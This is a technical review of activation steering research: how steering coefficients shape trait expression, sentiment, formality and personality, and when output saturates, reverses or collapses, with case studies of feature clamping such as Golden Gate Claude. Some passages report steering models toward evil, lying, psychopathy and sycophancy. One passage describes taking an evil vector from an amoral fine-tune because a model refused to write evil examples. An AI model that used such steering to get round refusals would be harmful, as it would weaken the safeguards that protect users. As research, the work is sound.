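Von Rütte and colleagues had reported a quadratic trend but did not make clear whether it applied only to small coefficients. In the theory, it holds only for small ones. In real models, the harm from steering eventually stops growing because of something the simplified model leaves out.

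### Why the prompt stops mattering

Real language models rescale each token's vector at every layer, and once more before computing the logits. This *normalisation* divides the vector by its length, which leaves mostly its direction and so limits the effect of adding a steering vector. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation, the combined vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the steering vector at a relative strength of 1. The similarity is 0.95 at a strength of 3 and 0.995 at 10, so more than tripling the strength from 3 to 10 hardly changes the direction.

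Taimeskhanov and colleagues used normalisation to prove what happens as the coefficient grows without limit. At the end of the model, the residual stream is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input, so R(α) can never exceed a fixed size. The term αv has no such limit and eventually dwarfs the other two. The final normalisation then leaves only the direction of v, and h, which carried the information about the prompt, no longer affects the logits.

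At that point, the model draws every token from the same list of probabilities, whatever the user asked and whatever it has written so far. A request to reschedule a meeting and a complaint about a broken boiler would get the same kind of incoherent text. Cross-entropy levels off because the predictions have stopped changing. In the simplified model, by contrast, all the probability ends up on the words with the highest M and cross-entropy keeps rising. In a real model, the final probabilities can be spread over many words. The proof assumes that every token position receives the push.

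At a coefficient of 200, the most likely words with the joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those with the sycophancy vector included "brilliant" and "impeccable". With the lying vector they included "truth" and "thieves", but a model that repeats words about lying isn't telling lies. At a high coefficient, a formality vector could similarly produce words about formality instead of formal writing.

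### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. The twelve concepts included joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and medicine, but not formality. For each vector, they averaged activations over 500 texts with the concept and 500 without it. Each point on a response curve is the average of a judge model's yes-or-no labels for 384 completions, 32 for each of 12 prompts.

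Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text had the predicted U-shape around 0 and levelled off at large coefficients in either direction. Next-token probabilities also behaved much as expected. As the coefficient grew, the probabilities of most tracked words rose and then fell, while a few words came to dominate. Vectors made from only 10 texts per set gave the same patterns.

The S-curve prediction was less reliable, and the paper's appendix describes it as "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and lying gave messier curves than joy. The theory also predicts that the words with the highest M will dominate at very high coefficients, but this was generally true only when the researchers steered at the last layer. A designer who steers at a middle layer has to generate some text at a very high coefficient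 to see which words the vector leads to.

The labels probably changed the shape of the curves too. The judge could answer yes for any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. If each word has a 1% chance of being a trait word, independently of the others, a 20-word completion contains at least one about 18% of the time. If the chance is 10%, this rises to 88%. A curve measured this way can be near its ceiling while 90% of the words are still neutral.

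Some curves fell where the theory predicts a rise. At certain strengths, the most likely next token was a full stop or a hyphen, and the language model produced degenerate text that the judge didn't count as showing the concept. The simplified model can't predict this because its vector raises the probability of the trait's own tokens and lowers the rest or leaves them unchanged. A real vector also raises the logits of unrelated tokens.

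Another dip was partly a measurement error. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the score rose, fell and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judge prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed most of the early spike. The correction is reasonable, but the researchers made it after seeing a curve that didn't fit the theory, so the cleaner curve is weaker support than one from a prompt fixed in advance would be.

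### Steering as a change in belief

A second theory reaches the S-curve from a different direction. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's behaviour as depending on the probability it assigns to a concept, such as having a certain persona. They call this probability a belief. Steering changes the belief that the model starts with, and examples in the prompt add evidence. On the log-odds scale, the two effects simply add up:

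log-odds = a·m + b + g(N)

Here m is the steering coefficient, the constant a measures how strongly the model responds to the vector, and b is the starting point. The term g(N) grows with the number of examples N, but each example adds less than the one before. For a fixed prompt, the log-odds are a straight line in m, so the probability follows a logistic curve.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about whether the model would say a given statement, using five personas that included psychopathy and moral nihilism. Each prompt contained 0 to 128 example answers in character, and they tried 33 coefficients from −10 to 10. They fitted the formula to the behaviour at some coefficients and used it to predict the average behaviour at others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the results, and three other models, one with 70 billion parameters, gave similar figures. On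 a fourth, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

If the effects of the prompt and the steering coefficient add, a formal email thread in the prompt shifts the whole response curve to the left, so a smaller coefficient gives the same formality. An assistant calibrated on short prompts would then be too formal when a user pastes in a long, formal correspondence. The evidence for this comes from yes-or-no answers averaged over many prompts, so it doesn't show that each prompt follows a smooth curve, or that the strength of a style in free text does.

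The formula also works only for moderate coefficients. The S-curve held between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. At much larger coefficients, the share of answers that matched the persona went to 0.5, even with a long run of examples in the prompt. This would be expected in the large-coefficient limit, because "yes" is the matching answer for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model whose answers no longer depend on the question matches half the time.

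### When the log-odds bend too

In both theories, the probability levels off because it can't go above 1, while the log-odds keep rising. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Steering Works* that the log-odds also level off. They used pairs of answers to the same request, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. *Preference* is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. *Utility* depends on their combined probability, which falls when the model starts to favour nonsense.

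Researchers tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Preference rose in a straight line at small coefficients, then the curve bent and flattened. Utility was highest near 0 and declined on both sides. The curves had much the same shape when the researchers scaled a change to the model's weights instead of a steering vector, so the bend isn't unique to steering vectors.

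Their explanation is that activations from ordinary text occupy a limited region, and that later layers handle activations outside it less reliably. They multiply the straight line by a factor D(m), which is close to 1 near that region and shrinks with distance from it:

preference = (a·m + β) · D(m) + b, with D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

For large m, the first term scales as m^(1−2p). The same formula can therefore describe preference that levels off, when p is ½, or preference that peaks and drifts back towards b, when p is larger.

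The formula fitted the measurements with R² above 0.95 in most settings, but this is weaker evidence than the high R² suggests, because each curve has up to nine adjustable constants. The fit also estimates the shape of D from the curve itself, without any measurement of how far the activations have moved from their usual region. Normalisation alone would also flatten the log-odds.

There is some evidence that a curve can reverse without any unusual activations. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* tests a method that adds a bias directly to the logits of selected tokens. On one dataset with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at producing the target characteristic rose from 65% at a bias of 1.0 to 85% at 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5. According to the paper, a large bias overrides the context, so the model picks words that are typical of the characteristic but don't fit the sentence. This makes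 the text less fluent and the characteristic harder for the judge to recognise.

### Saturation, reversal and collapse

A curve that stops rising can mean three different things, and each calls for a different response.

| Problem | Trait score as the coefficient rises | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Stays level | Can still be coherent and on topic |
| Reversal | Falls | Often less fluent, but may still answer the prompt |
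| Collapse | Can be high, low or erratic | Repetitive, incoherent or unrelated to the prompt |

*Saturation* may come from the measurement. If a judge labels emails yes or no and already labels every one yes, the trait may still be getting stronger. Comparing neighbouring settings in pairs, as with verbal levels, will show whether the trait is still increasing. If it isn't, the designer can end the scale there or try another layer or vector.

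Some controls reach their full effect almost at once. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) tests a method that multiplies certain numbers in the attention mechanism by a scaling factor instead of adding a vector. The factor worked like an on/off switch, while steering more layers increased the effect smoothly. The effect here is how far the model's internal representations moved, so the text may not change as smoothly. Still, if a coefficient's effect jumps straight to its maximum, changing the number of steered layers is worth a try.

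A curve can also be flat because the sweep stopped at too small a coefficient. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered with sparse-autoencoder features, and most features at a late layer of a 9-billion-parameter model needed larger coefficients than the researchers had tried. A designer who mistook this for saturation would give up on a vector that works at larger coefficients.

*Reversal* means the coefficient is past the peak, so adding more of the vector won't help. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found this inverted-U shape across its 50 behaviours. Reading some of the texts around the peak is also useful, because the judge may have counted loosely related words as the trait on the way up, as it did for evil.

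*Collapse* is the hardest to see in a trait score, because repetitive text can score high. It can also appear suddenly when a designer changes the steering layer. In a 2-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* used the same coefficients at layers 22 and 24. Activations were about 2.5 times as long at layer 24, which strengthened the steering by the same factor, and the text collapsed.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first raising the coefficient until the model collapses, which happens when the next-token probabilities concentrate on a few tokens or stop depending on the prompt. The designer then searches below that point for the strongest setting that keeps quality acceptable. The first step takes little compute because it needs only next-token probabilities for a few different prompts, with no generated text or judge. The second still needs the full sweep, because the theory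 doesn't predict which coefficient between 0 and collapse will change a particular email from casual to formal.

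## What coefficient sweeps show for sentiment, formality and personality

A sweep rarely shows the whole S-curve, because a model starts partway along it. A model that is already calm starts near the top, so a calmness vector can make it only slightly calmer, while a model that is almost never careless starts at the bottom of the carelessness curve. Measured curves therefore differ a lot between traits, even when researchers make every vector the same way and add it to the same model.

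### Ten personality traits in one model

*PERSONA* steers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards both ends of each Big Five trait with *persona vectors*, a method that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. A large language model turns a description of the trait into 40 questions and five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. Applying the usual subtraction to Qwen's answers under the two kinds of prompt gives the vector. The researchers used half the questions to make the vectors and the other half to test them. GPT-4.1-mini scored the steered answers from 0 to 100.

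| Trait | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Inventive | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

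"Solitary" comes closest to an even scale, with steps of 15.8 and 16.1 points, though it reaches only 62. "Careless" gains 81 points in the first step and 12 in the second, which looks like a switch, but the sweep has no settings between 0 and 1 and may have missed a gradual rise. "Nervous" gains more in the second step than in the first, so a slider with evenly spaced coefficients would put most of the change near the top.

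The model already scores high on "calm", "dependable" and "compassionate" without steering, so positive coefficients hardly change those scores. A coefficient of −1 lowers "calm" from 96.1 to 54.8, "dependable" from 93.5 to 68.9 and "compassionate" from 90.8 to 71.8. A compassion slider for this model therefore needs most of its levels below zero.

The researchers attribute the weak response of "self-interested" to safety training, but the trait could also be at the bottom of an S-curve. "Nervous" gained 6.4 points between coefficients of −1 and 0, then 33 and 51 in the next two steps. The gains for "self-interested" were also growing when the sweep ended, from 4.9 points to 8.2. Testing larger coefficients and measuring coherence at each one would help to separate the two explanations.

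*PERSONA* also reports a strong linear relationship between the coefficient and personality scores in a second test, in which the steered model responded to scenarios based on a 44-item questionnaire. The correlations exceeded 0.9 for most traits, but a correlation that high is easy to reach with so few settings. For example, the three "careless" scores in the table have a correlation of 0.92 with the coefficient, although 87% of the rise happens in one step.

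In the paper's check on general ability, accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, went from 0.71 to 0.70 with steering. The system chose its own coefficients in that test and set them close to 0 for knowledge questions, so the result doesn't show how a large coefficient affects general ability either.

### Traits that the model already shows

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) made persona vectors for 53 traits and swept coefficients from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. They call a trait *natural* if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains no more than 10 points at the top coefficient. A *steerable* trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. The rest are *intractable*, either because the score barely moves or because the model refuses to write the examples needed to make the vector.

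Of 53 traits, 28 were steerable in Qwen3-8B, 24 were natural and 1 was intractable. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and 6 were intractable. Both models already showed all nine traits that describe a good agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented. Exaggerated styles moved the most. Hyperbole had the largest gain in both models, followed by impoliteness in Qwen and playfulness in gpt-oss. The models differed most on general personality and style, where 16 of 19 traits were steerable in Qwen and only 7 in gpt-oss.

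Zeng and colleagues conclude that a slider is the wrong metaphor, because steering amplifies departures from a model's defaults and barely affects the defaults. But they did not test negative coefficients, which they list among the controls they left out. The drops in calmness and dependability at −1 in Qwen2.5-7B suggest that a default trait can vary widely at negative coefficients.

The labels also don't show the shape of the curve. By the 10-point rule, "self-interested" in the *PERSONA* table would count as steerable because its score rose from 8 to 21. A trait whose score peaked at a coefficient of 1.5 and then fell back could count as intractable. The rule uses only the trait score, so a trait labeled steerable may reach its top score in incoherent text.

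Still, the starting score helps a designer decide where to look, and measuring it takes only 20 to 40 unsteered answers. A full sweep of five layers and six coefficients took about 10 hours per trait on one GPU for Qwen. Zeng and colleagues found that the starting score alone predicted the label for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss, though some of this agreement is automatic because the label depends on the starting score.

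Starting scores also help explain how traits combine. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen towards all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits, with both coefficients at 2.5. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than they did alone. All 40 pairs consisted of two steerable traits and no natural ones, perhaps because the model shows natural traits without help. The experiment used only the largest coefficient, so it doesn't show whether two moderate settings would interfere as often.

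### Past the peak

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, pushed much harder. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, multiplying vectors made from 200 examples per behaviour. Their 50 behaviours included personality traits, harmful tendencies such as deception, recognisable types such as pirates and vegans, style cues such as double spacing, and public figures such as Marie Curie. In January 2026 they revised the paper and retitled it *What Can We Actually Steer?*

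Trait scores, as rated by GPT-4.1, rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached 0 at large coefficients. Most behaviours had a negative slope across the whole range, but this can happen even when a vector works well at the first few settings, if most of the sweep lies past the peak. A sweep from 1 to 20 may also have few points on the rising side, which is the part a designer would use.

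A minority of behaviours, mostly to do with style and formatting, gained from stronger steering. This may be because a judge can still recognise double spacing in incoherent text, but can recognise compassion only in a reply that makes sense. If so, the extra range is of little use to someone who also needs readable text.

The paper is inconsistent about which kinds of trait respond best. In its description of the sweep, personality traits peaked lower and faded earlier than persona types and style cues, but in its comparison of average scores they came far ahead of persona types, at 90.8 against 67.1. Harmful tendencies averaged 71.3. Public figures came last in both accounts, with an average of 51.4.

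Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can change how a model talks but can't supply the facts that an impression of Marie Curie needs. This is plausible, though the steering was also too strong for many answers. Steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance, while answers prompted with a description of the persona averaged about 88 for coherence. The gaps between behaviours might be smaller if each were compared at its best usable setting.

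They also found that vectors made from more examples still worked well at larger coefficients. For the vegan persona, vectors from small datasets peaked at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose. They attribute this to less noise in the vector, but they also report that the difference between the two sets' activations shrinks as examples are added. Suppose a vector from 10 examples has length 12 and one from 100 examples has length 8. Coefficients of 4 and 6 then give pushes of the same size, so part of the apparent benefit of more data comes only from the vector being shorter. Plotting the curves against relative strength would show how much of the benefit is real.

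### Steering a questionnaire and steering prose

Most steering vectors are built from two extremes of a trait, which may be a poor basis for the levels in between. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, tried to include those levels. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They recorded the model's activations as it read each character's self-description, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

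They added the vector at the last token of the prompt, in every layer. The text stayed coherent at coefficients up to 0.4 in either direction and turned to gibberish beyond that. In the main test, the model chose the five statements that suited it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones. With the best version of the vector, raising the coefficient increased the number of extraverted choices and never reduced it. The change came in jumps because only six results were possible, from zero to five extraverted statements. The jumps were also unevenly spaced, so even with a graded training set, equal steps in the coefficient didn't give equal steps in extraversion.

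When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the model's choices stayed extraverted at every coefficient. The additive formula from Bigelow and colleagues allows for this, because a strong description could shift the curve too far for a coefficient of −0.4 to bring it back. A designer's slider may therefore stop working when a user writes their own persona into the prompt.

The same vectors seemed to have very little effect on open-ended answers. However, Frising and Balcells could easily have missed a small effect, because they read samples of the text without scoring them and the questions included "What are the primary colors?", which leaves little room for personality.

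*The Steerable Self*, presented at ICML 2026, had more success with small Llama models. It compared activation addition with steering along a classifier's direction and with *directional ablation*, which removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. Activation addition gave the most consistent response to the coefficient, both towards and away from each Big Five trait, and raised the judge's average scores by about 25% at the best layer. The other two methods did not shift behaviour reliably. A 25% rise could mean going from 40 to 50 or from 72 to 90, so little can be inferred from it about the range a slider would cover.

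### Does the middle sound mild?

Sentiment and formality have an obvious neutral point, so a sweep can usefully test whether text moves away from it gradually. bamdad's formality scores for Llama-3.1-8B kept rising until the text broke down. This is encouraging, but the scores came from a crude count of words, so the mildly formal emails in the middle of the sweep could have been casual sentences with formal phrases dropped in.

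For sentiment, *SENSESHIFT* (2026) includes a steering method that aims for a target value on a continuous scale. It builds the vector from sentences whose sentiment scores are beyond 0.9 in either direction, and sets the multiplier according to the target. If the multiplier is proportional to the target, a request for mild approval can produce neutral or gushing text unless sentiment changes roughly linearly with the multiplier.

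Research on interpersonal warmth shows the effect of intermediate settings more clearly. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) steers with a single neuron and has three models rate the replies without access to the settings. Between 0 and ±0.4, all three raters generally scored the replies as more distant and less warm, but some intermediate settings came out in the wrong order. At ±0.5, distance stopped rising and coherence dropped, and the paper describes those replies as vaguer rather than colder. Intermediate settings therefore produce intermediate levels of warmth on average, but a designer who used every tested setting as a level might find two adjacent levels in the wrong order.

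*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compares steering with text meant to put simulated survey respondents in a certain mood. For gratitude, the effect of steering rose steadily with strength, from smaller than the text's effect at the lowest strength to larger at the highest, so some strength in between should match the text. For a feeling of lacking control, even the lowest strength had a larger effect than the text. At the highest strength, the researchers' program could read only 72% of the gratitude answers and 77% of the lack-of-control answers, so the scores at that strength cover only those answers.

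These are all averages, which can hide a mixture of extremes, as one result from Zeng and colleagues suggests. gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil examples, so they took an evil vector from a version of the model trained to be amoral and added it to the original. The highest average score was 61.6, with a reported spread of 44.4. If that spread is a standard deviation across replies, most replies must have been either very evil or hardly evil at all. Scores between 0 and 100 that average 61.6 can have a standard deviation of at most 48.6, and only if every reply scores exactly 0 or 100.

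The model's refusals probably caused much of this. In some replies, the reasoning says that the answer is heading towards harmful content and then changes course. Formality has no equivalent of a refusal, so it may change more gradually. The *PERSONA* score of 45.6 for "nervous" could also come from a mixture of very different scores, which a plot of the individual scores would show.

Scores also depend on how the judge's prompt is worded, which limits how precisely the middle of a curve can be read. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), which steers models towards informal language, rescored 120 texts using two rewordings of its formality judge's prompt. The original scores had a correlation of about 0.77 with those from each rewording, and 89% of the texts changed by less than 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls the judge relatively insensitive to rewording, which is fair for telling formal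 text from casual text. But five evenly spaced levels on that scale are only 0.25 apart, so a change of 0.20 is most of a level.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

A smooth average can also include prompts on which raising the coefficient weakens the trait. For each prompt, Tan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logit difference m as the coefficient changed, and called the slope *steerability*. If three prompts have slopes of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.7, the average is 0.6 and the vector appears to work, even though raising the coefficient makes the trait less likely on the third prompt.

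According to Bas and Novak's summary of those tests, many behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength, and for some the vector had the opposite of the intended effect.

A prompt can have a negative slope even when the vector pushes it in the right direction, because the sweep may have gone past the coefficient where the trait peaks. Fitting the slope only to small coefficients near 0 avoids most of this confusion. A designer can compute this slope for each test prompt and count how many are negative. If an email assistant's "more formal" button makes one email in ten more casual, changing the coefficient won't fix the problem.

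Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relationship between the average trait score and how far apart the activations for the two sets of examples were (correlation −0.045). Such a relationship would help predict which vectors will be reliable. They may have missed one because they used a single layer and averaged over a range of coefficients, many of which were too large. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) sets up a finer test, correlating the Tan slope with a range of separation measures for each combination of dataset and layer.

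### The same number in different models

The coefficients in these sweeps are in different units, and the scores come from different judges.

| Source | What the coefficient multiplies | Where the push goes | Coefficients tested | Who scored the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PERSONA* | Difference between averages | One layer | −1 to 2 | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Zeng and colleagues | Difference between averages | One layer | 0 to 2.5 | gpt-oss-20b |
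| Bas and Novak | Difference between averages | Layer 15 | 1 to 20 | GPT-4.1 |
| Frising and Balcells | Direction from regression | Every layer, last prompt token | Coherent up to ±0.4 | Count of chosen statements |

The limit of 0.4 in the last row therefore doesn't mean that Llama 3.3 70B is more fragile than the other models. Even the first three rows aren't directly comparable, because the vectors differ in length. Zeng and colleagues also used gpt-oss-20b to grade its own answers, which they acknowledge could bias the comparison with Qwen.

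A coefficient that works for one version of a model doesn't always work for another. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* used coefficients chosen to keep the text coherent. For sycophancy in Apertus-8B at layer 16, the coefficient was 0.2 before instruction training and 0.5 after it. For evil in OLMo-3-7B, it rose only from 0.5 to 0.55. A steered assistant will probably need a new sweep when it is updated to a new release of the same model.

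Comparing models at equal coherence avoids having to compare coefficient units. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports the average trait score that each method reaches when coherence is 80 out of 100. The plain difference-of-means vector scored 46.1 on Llama-3.2-3B, 49.8 on Llama-3.1-8B and 74.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. The best method in the same comparison scored 91.8, 99.1 and 87.2, so the Llama models could show the traits strongly at that coherence, and their low scores were due to the plain vector. Gaps between model families in a sweep may therefore reflect how the vector was made as much as the models themselves, which is also a reason for caution about the gap between Qwen and gpt-oss.

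### Guessing the coefficient before the sweep

Vectors from a sparse autoencoder offer a way to estimate, before steering, which features will need large coefficients. For each feature, *Look Before You Steer* measures the smallest coefficient that raises the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. The researchers tried to predict this coefficient from the feature's direction alone.

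Their idea is that pushing the activation along one feature also moves it along similar ones, as happens with overlapping trait vectors. A feature with many close neighbours should therefore need a smaller coefficient than an isolated one, as long as the neighbours also promote refusal.

As predicted, features that were more similar to their nearest neighbours tended to need smaller steering coefficients. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a feature's average similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours had a rank correlation of −0.55 with the coefficient it needed. The correlation was −0.29 at the same layer of the 2-billion-parameter version, and the relationship disappeared near the end of that model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest correlation for any neighbour measure was −0.27. In Qwen3-8B, the measure helped to predict whether a feature would work at all, but not which of the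 working features needed larger coefficients.

The neighbour measures help rank features but don't predict the coefficient each one needs. A regression on them explained almost none of the variation in that coefficient, partly because the researchers tested only a few values, such as 3, 5, 10 and 20, and many features tied. Their refusal detector also caught only 57.5% of refusals, which probably made the required coefficients look higher than they were. A designer with 50 candidate features for formality could use the ranking to decide which to sweep first, if the result carries over from refusal to style, which the researchers did not test.

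## Feature clamping and obsessive behaviour

A designer who has found a formality feature in a sparse autoencoder can add the feature's vector with a coefficient, like any other steering vector, or clamp the feature's activation at a fixed value. In Anthropic's 2024 research on Claude 3 Sonnet, clamping one feature at a high value made the model claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Replacing a feature's contribution

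A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as a sum of feature vectors. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper behind the bridge demonstration, write the sum as

x̂ = b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where wᵢ is the vector for feature i, fᵢ is that feature's activation on the current token, and b is a constant vector. An activation fᵢ is never negative, and most are 0. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The sum doesn't reproduce x exactly. The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which leaves a remainder, x − x̂.

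To clamp feature i at a value c, a researcher replaces fᵢwᵢ with cwᵢ in the sum and, as *AxBench* (2025) describes the procedure, adds the remainder back. The unchanged terms cancel, which leaves

x ← x + (c − fᵢ)wᵢ

If the researcher left out the remainder, the later layers would work from an approximation of the text, and the output could change for reasons unrelated to the feature. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids this risk by using the feature's vector as an ordinary steering vector, without substituting the autoencoder's reconstruction.

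The formula shows that clamping is steering with a coefficient, c − fᵢ, that changes from token to token. Here is an invented example with a bridge feature whose highest activation on ordinary text is 5.

| Word in the text | Ordinary activation | After adding 2 | After clamping at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thursday" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "ferry" | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| "Gate", in "Golden Gate Bridge" | 5 | 7 | 2 |

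Clamping removes the differences between words that adding preserves, such as the gap of 5 between "Gate" and "Thursday". A clamp at 2 puts a bridge signal on "Thursday", where the bridge is irrelevant, and weakens the signal on a real mention of the bridge. A designer who does this to get slightly more of a concept would get less of it wherever the text is already about that concept.

At high settings, adding and clamping have almost the same effect. With a setting of 50, adding gives activations between 50 and 55, and clamping gives exactly 50. On a word like "Thursday", where the feature is normally inactive, the two are identical at every setting. Obsessive behaviour therefore doesn't depend on clamping. In ordinary text, the activation rises when the text mentions the bridge and falls when it moves on. Under either kind of steering, the activation stays high, so every later word is more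 likely to lead back to the bridge.

Adding a steering vector takes less compute than clamping, which requires the autoencoder to compute fᵢ for each new token. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) computes its steering vector once, by multiplying the feature's vector by the coefficient and by the feature's highest activation in training, and then stores it. A coefficient of 1 therefore adds as much of the feature as the strongest example contained, and this amount depends on which texts the researcher searched for that example.

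### Golden Gate Claude

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes clamping several features of Claude 3 Sonnet to multiples of their highest observed activation. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. A feature for code errors, clamped to 3 times its maximum, made the model invent an error message for a correct program. Setting the same feature to −5 times its maximum made the model overlook a real bug and predict the output the program would have given without the bug.

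When Anthropic clamped Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, the model started to identify as the bridge. Claude would normally answer a question about its physical form by saying that it is an AI model and has none. Anthropic reported that, with the feature amplified, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described the model as "effectively obsessed".

Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic gave the public 24 hours of access to a version of the model with this feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

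The prompt still influenced these answers, since paying a toll is a way to spend $10 and a car in love makes a story. The model had therefore not reached the large-coefficient limit, where the prompt stops mattering. The demonstration shows that a very high setting can bring one concept into nearly every reply while the writing remains fluent.

Clamping the bridge feature to ten times its maximum doesn't show that mentions of the bridge increase gradually with the clamp value. That setting is far outside the feature's range in ordinary text, and the examples don't include settings such as half or twice the maximum. A sudden jump from no mention to constant mention would have produced the same answers at ten times the maximum as a gradual increase.

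It is also not certain what a low setting of this feature would mean. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 of the feature's activations fitted its description, on a scale from 0 to 3. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occurred on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the paper, argues that the feature's name is therefore misleading. By the paper's own ratings, the text is irrelevant to the bridge in the median case where the feature is active. The post estimates by eye from the paper's graph that fewer than 10% of the activations are high enough to fit the name.

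A reply to the post argues that activations should count in proportion to their size, because removing small ones changes the model's predictions less than removing large ones. Templeton and colleagues also point out that the largest activations affect behaviour most. This is a reasonable defence of the feature's name, but it matters less to someone building a control, who needs to know what the model writes at low settings. The feature's vector has the same direction at any setting, so a small push could make mentions of the bridge slightly more likely. It could also favour monuments and tourism in general. The quickest way to find out is to generate text at low settings and read it.

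### The Eiffel Tower in Llama

A later experiment tried to reproduce the obsession in a model with public weights, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. The feature came from layer 15 of 32, and its highest activation in the autoencoder's training data was 4.77. The coefficient that worked depended on the prompt. Adding the feature's vector with a coefficient of 8 made the model answer "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, while 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When asked for ideas for starting a business, the model showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

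Copying Anthropic's multiples would have meant using coefficients between about 24 and 48, but anything above 20 almost always gave gibberish. The experimenters couldn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the same multiple of a feature's maximum can be stronger relative to the activations in one model than in another. Activations at layer 15 of this model have a length of about 15, so steering at 10 times the maximum would add a vector more than three times as long as the activation. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the vector added at 10 times the maximum may have been much smaller relative to the activations.

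The experimenters generated answers to 50 general instructions at each coefficient. A judge model, gpt-oss, scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. At low coefficients the model behaved normally and never mentioned the tower. Around a relative strength of one half, mentions of the tower rose while fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. Beyond that, all three scores fell, and the output became strings such as "E E E E".

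The range of coefficients between no effect and collapse was narrow, and results within it varied widely from prompt to prompt. The experimenters steered the model with the best coefficient from the sweep and tested it on 400 instructions. They compared the steered model with an unsteered one whose system prompt required a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response.

| | Concept | Instruction-following | Fluency | Combined score |
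|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added vector | 1.03 | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| System prompt | – | – | 1.55 | 1.67 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings, averaged over all answers. An answer scores 0 if any of its ratings is 0, and at least 1 otherwise, because the lowest non-zero rating is 1. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at least 56% of the steered answers got a 0 on at least one measure, although the average ratings of 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78 could suggest that the answers were mediocre across the board.

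When the experimenters clamped the feature at the same coefficient instead, the model included the tower more often, with no loss of fluency or instruction-following. They suggested that clamping might counteract other features that suppress the concept, but did not test this. If they used the clamping formula above, the improvement can't come from stronger steering, because c − fᵢ is never larger than c. It might come from steadier steering, since clamping adds less on tokens where the model is already writing about the tower. But *AxBench* found that adding worked better than clamping on Google's Gemma models, so neither method is a safe default.

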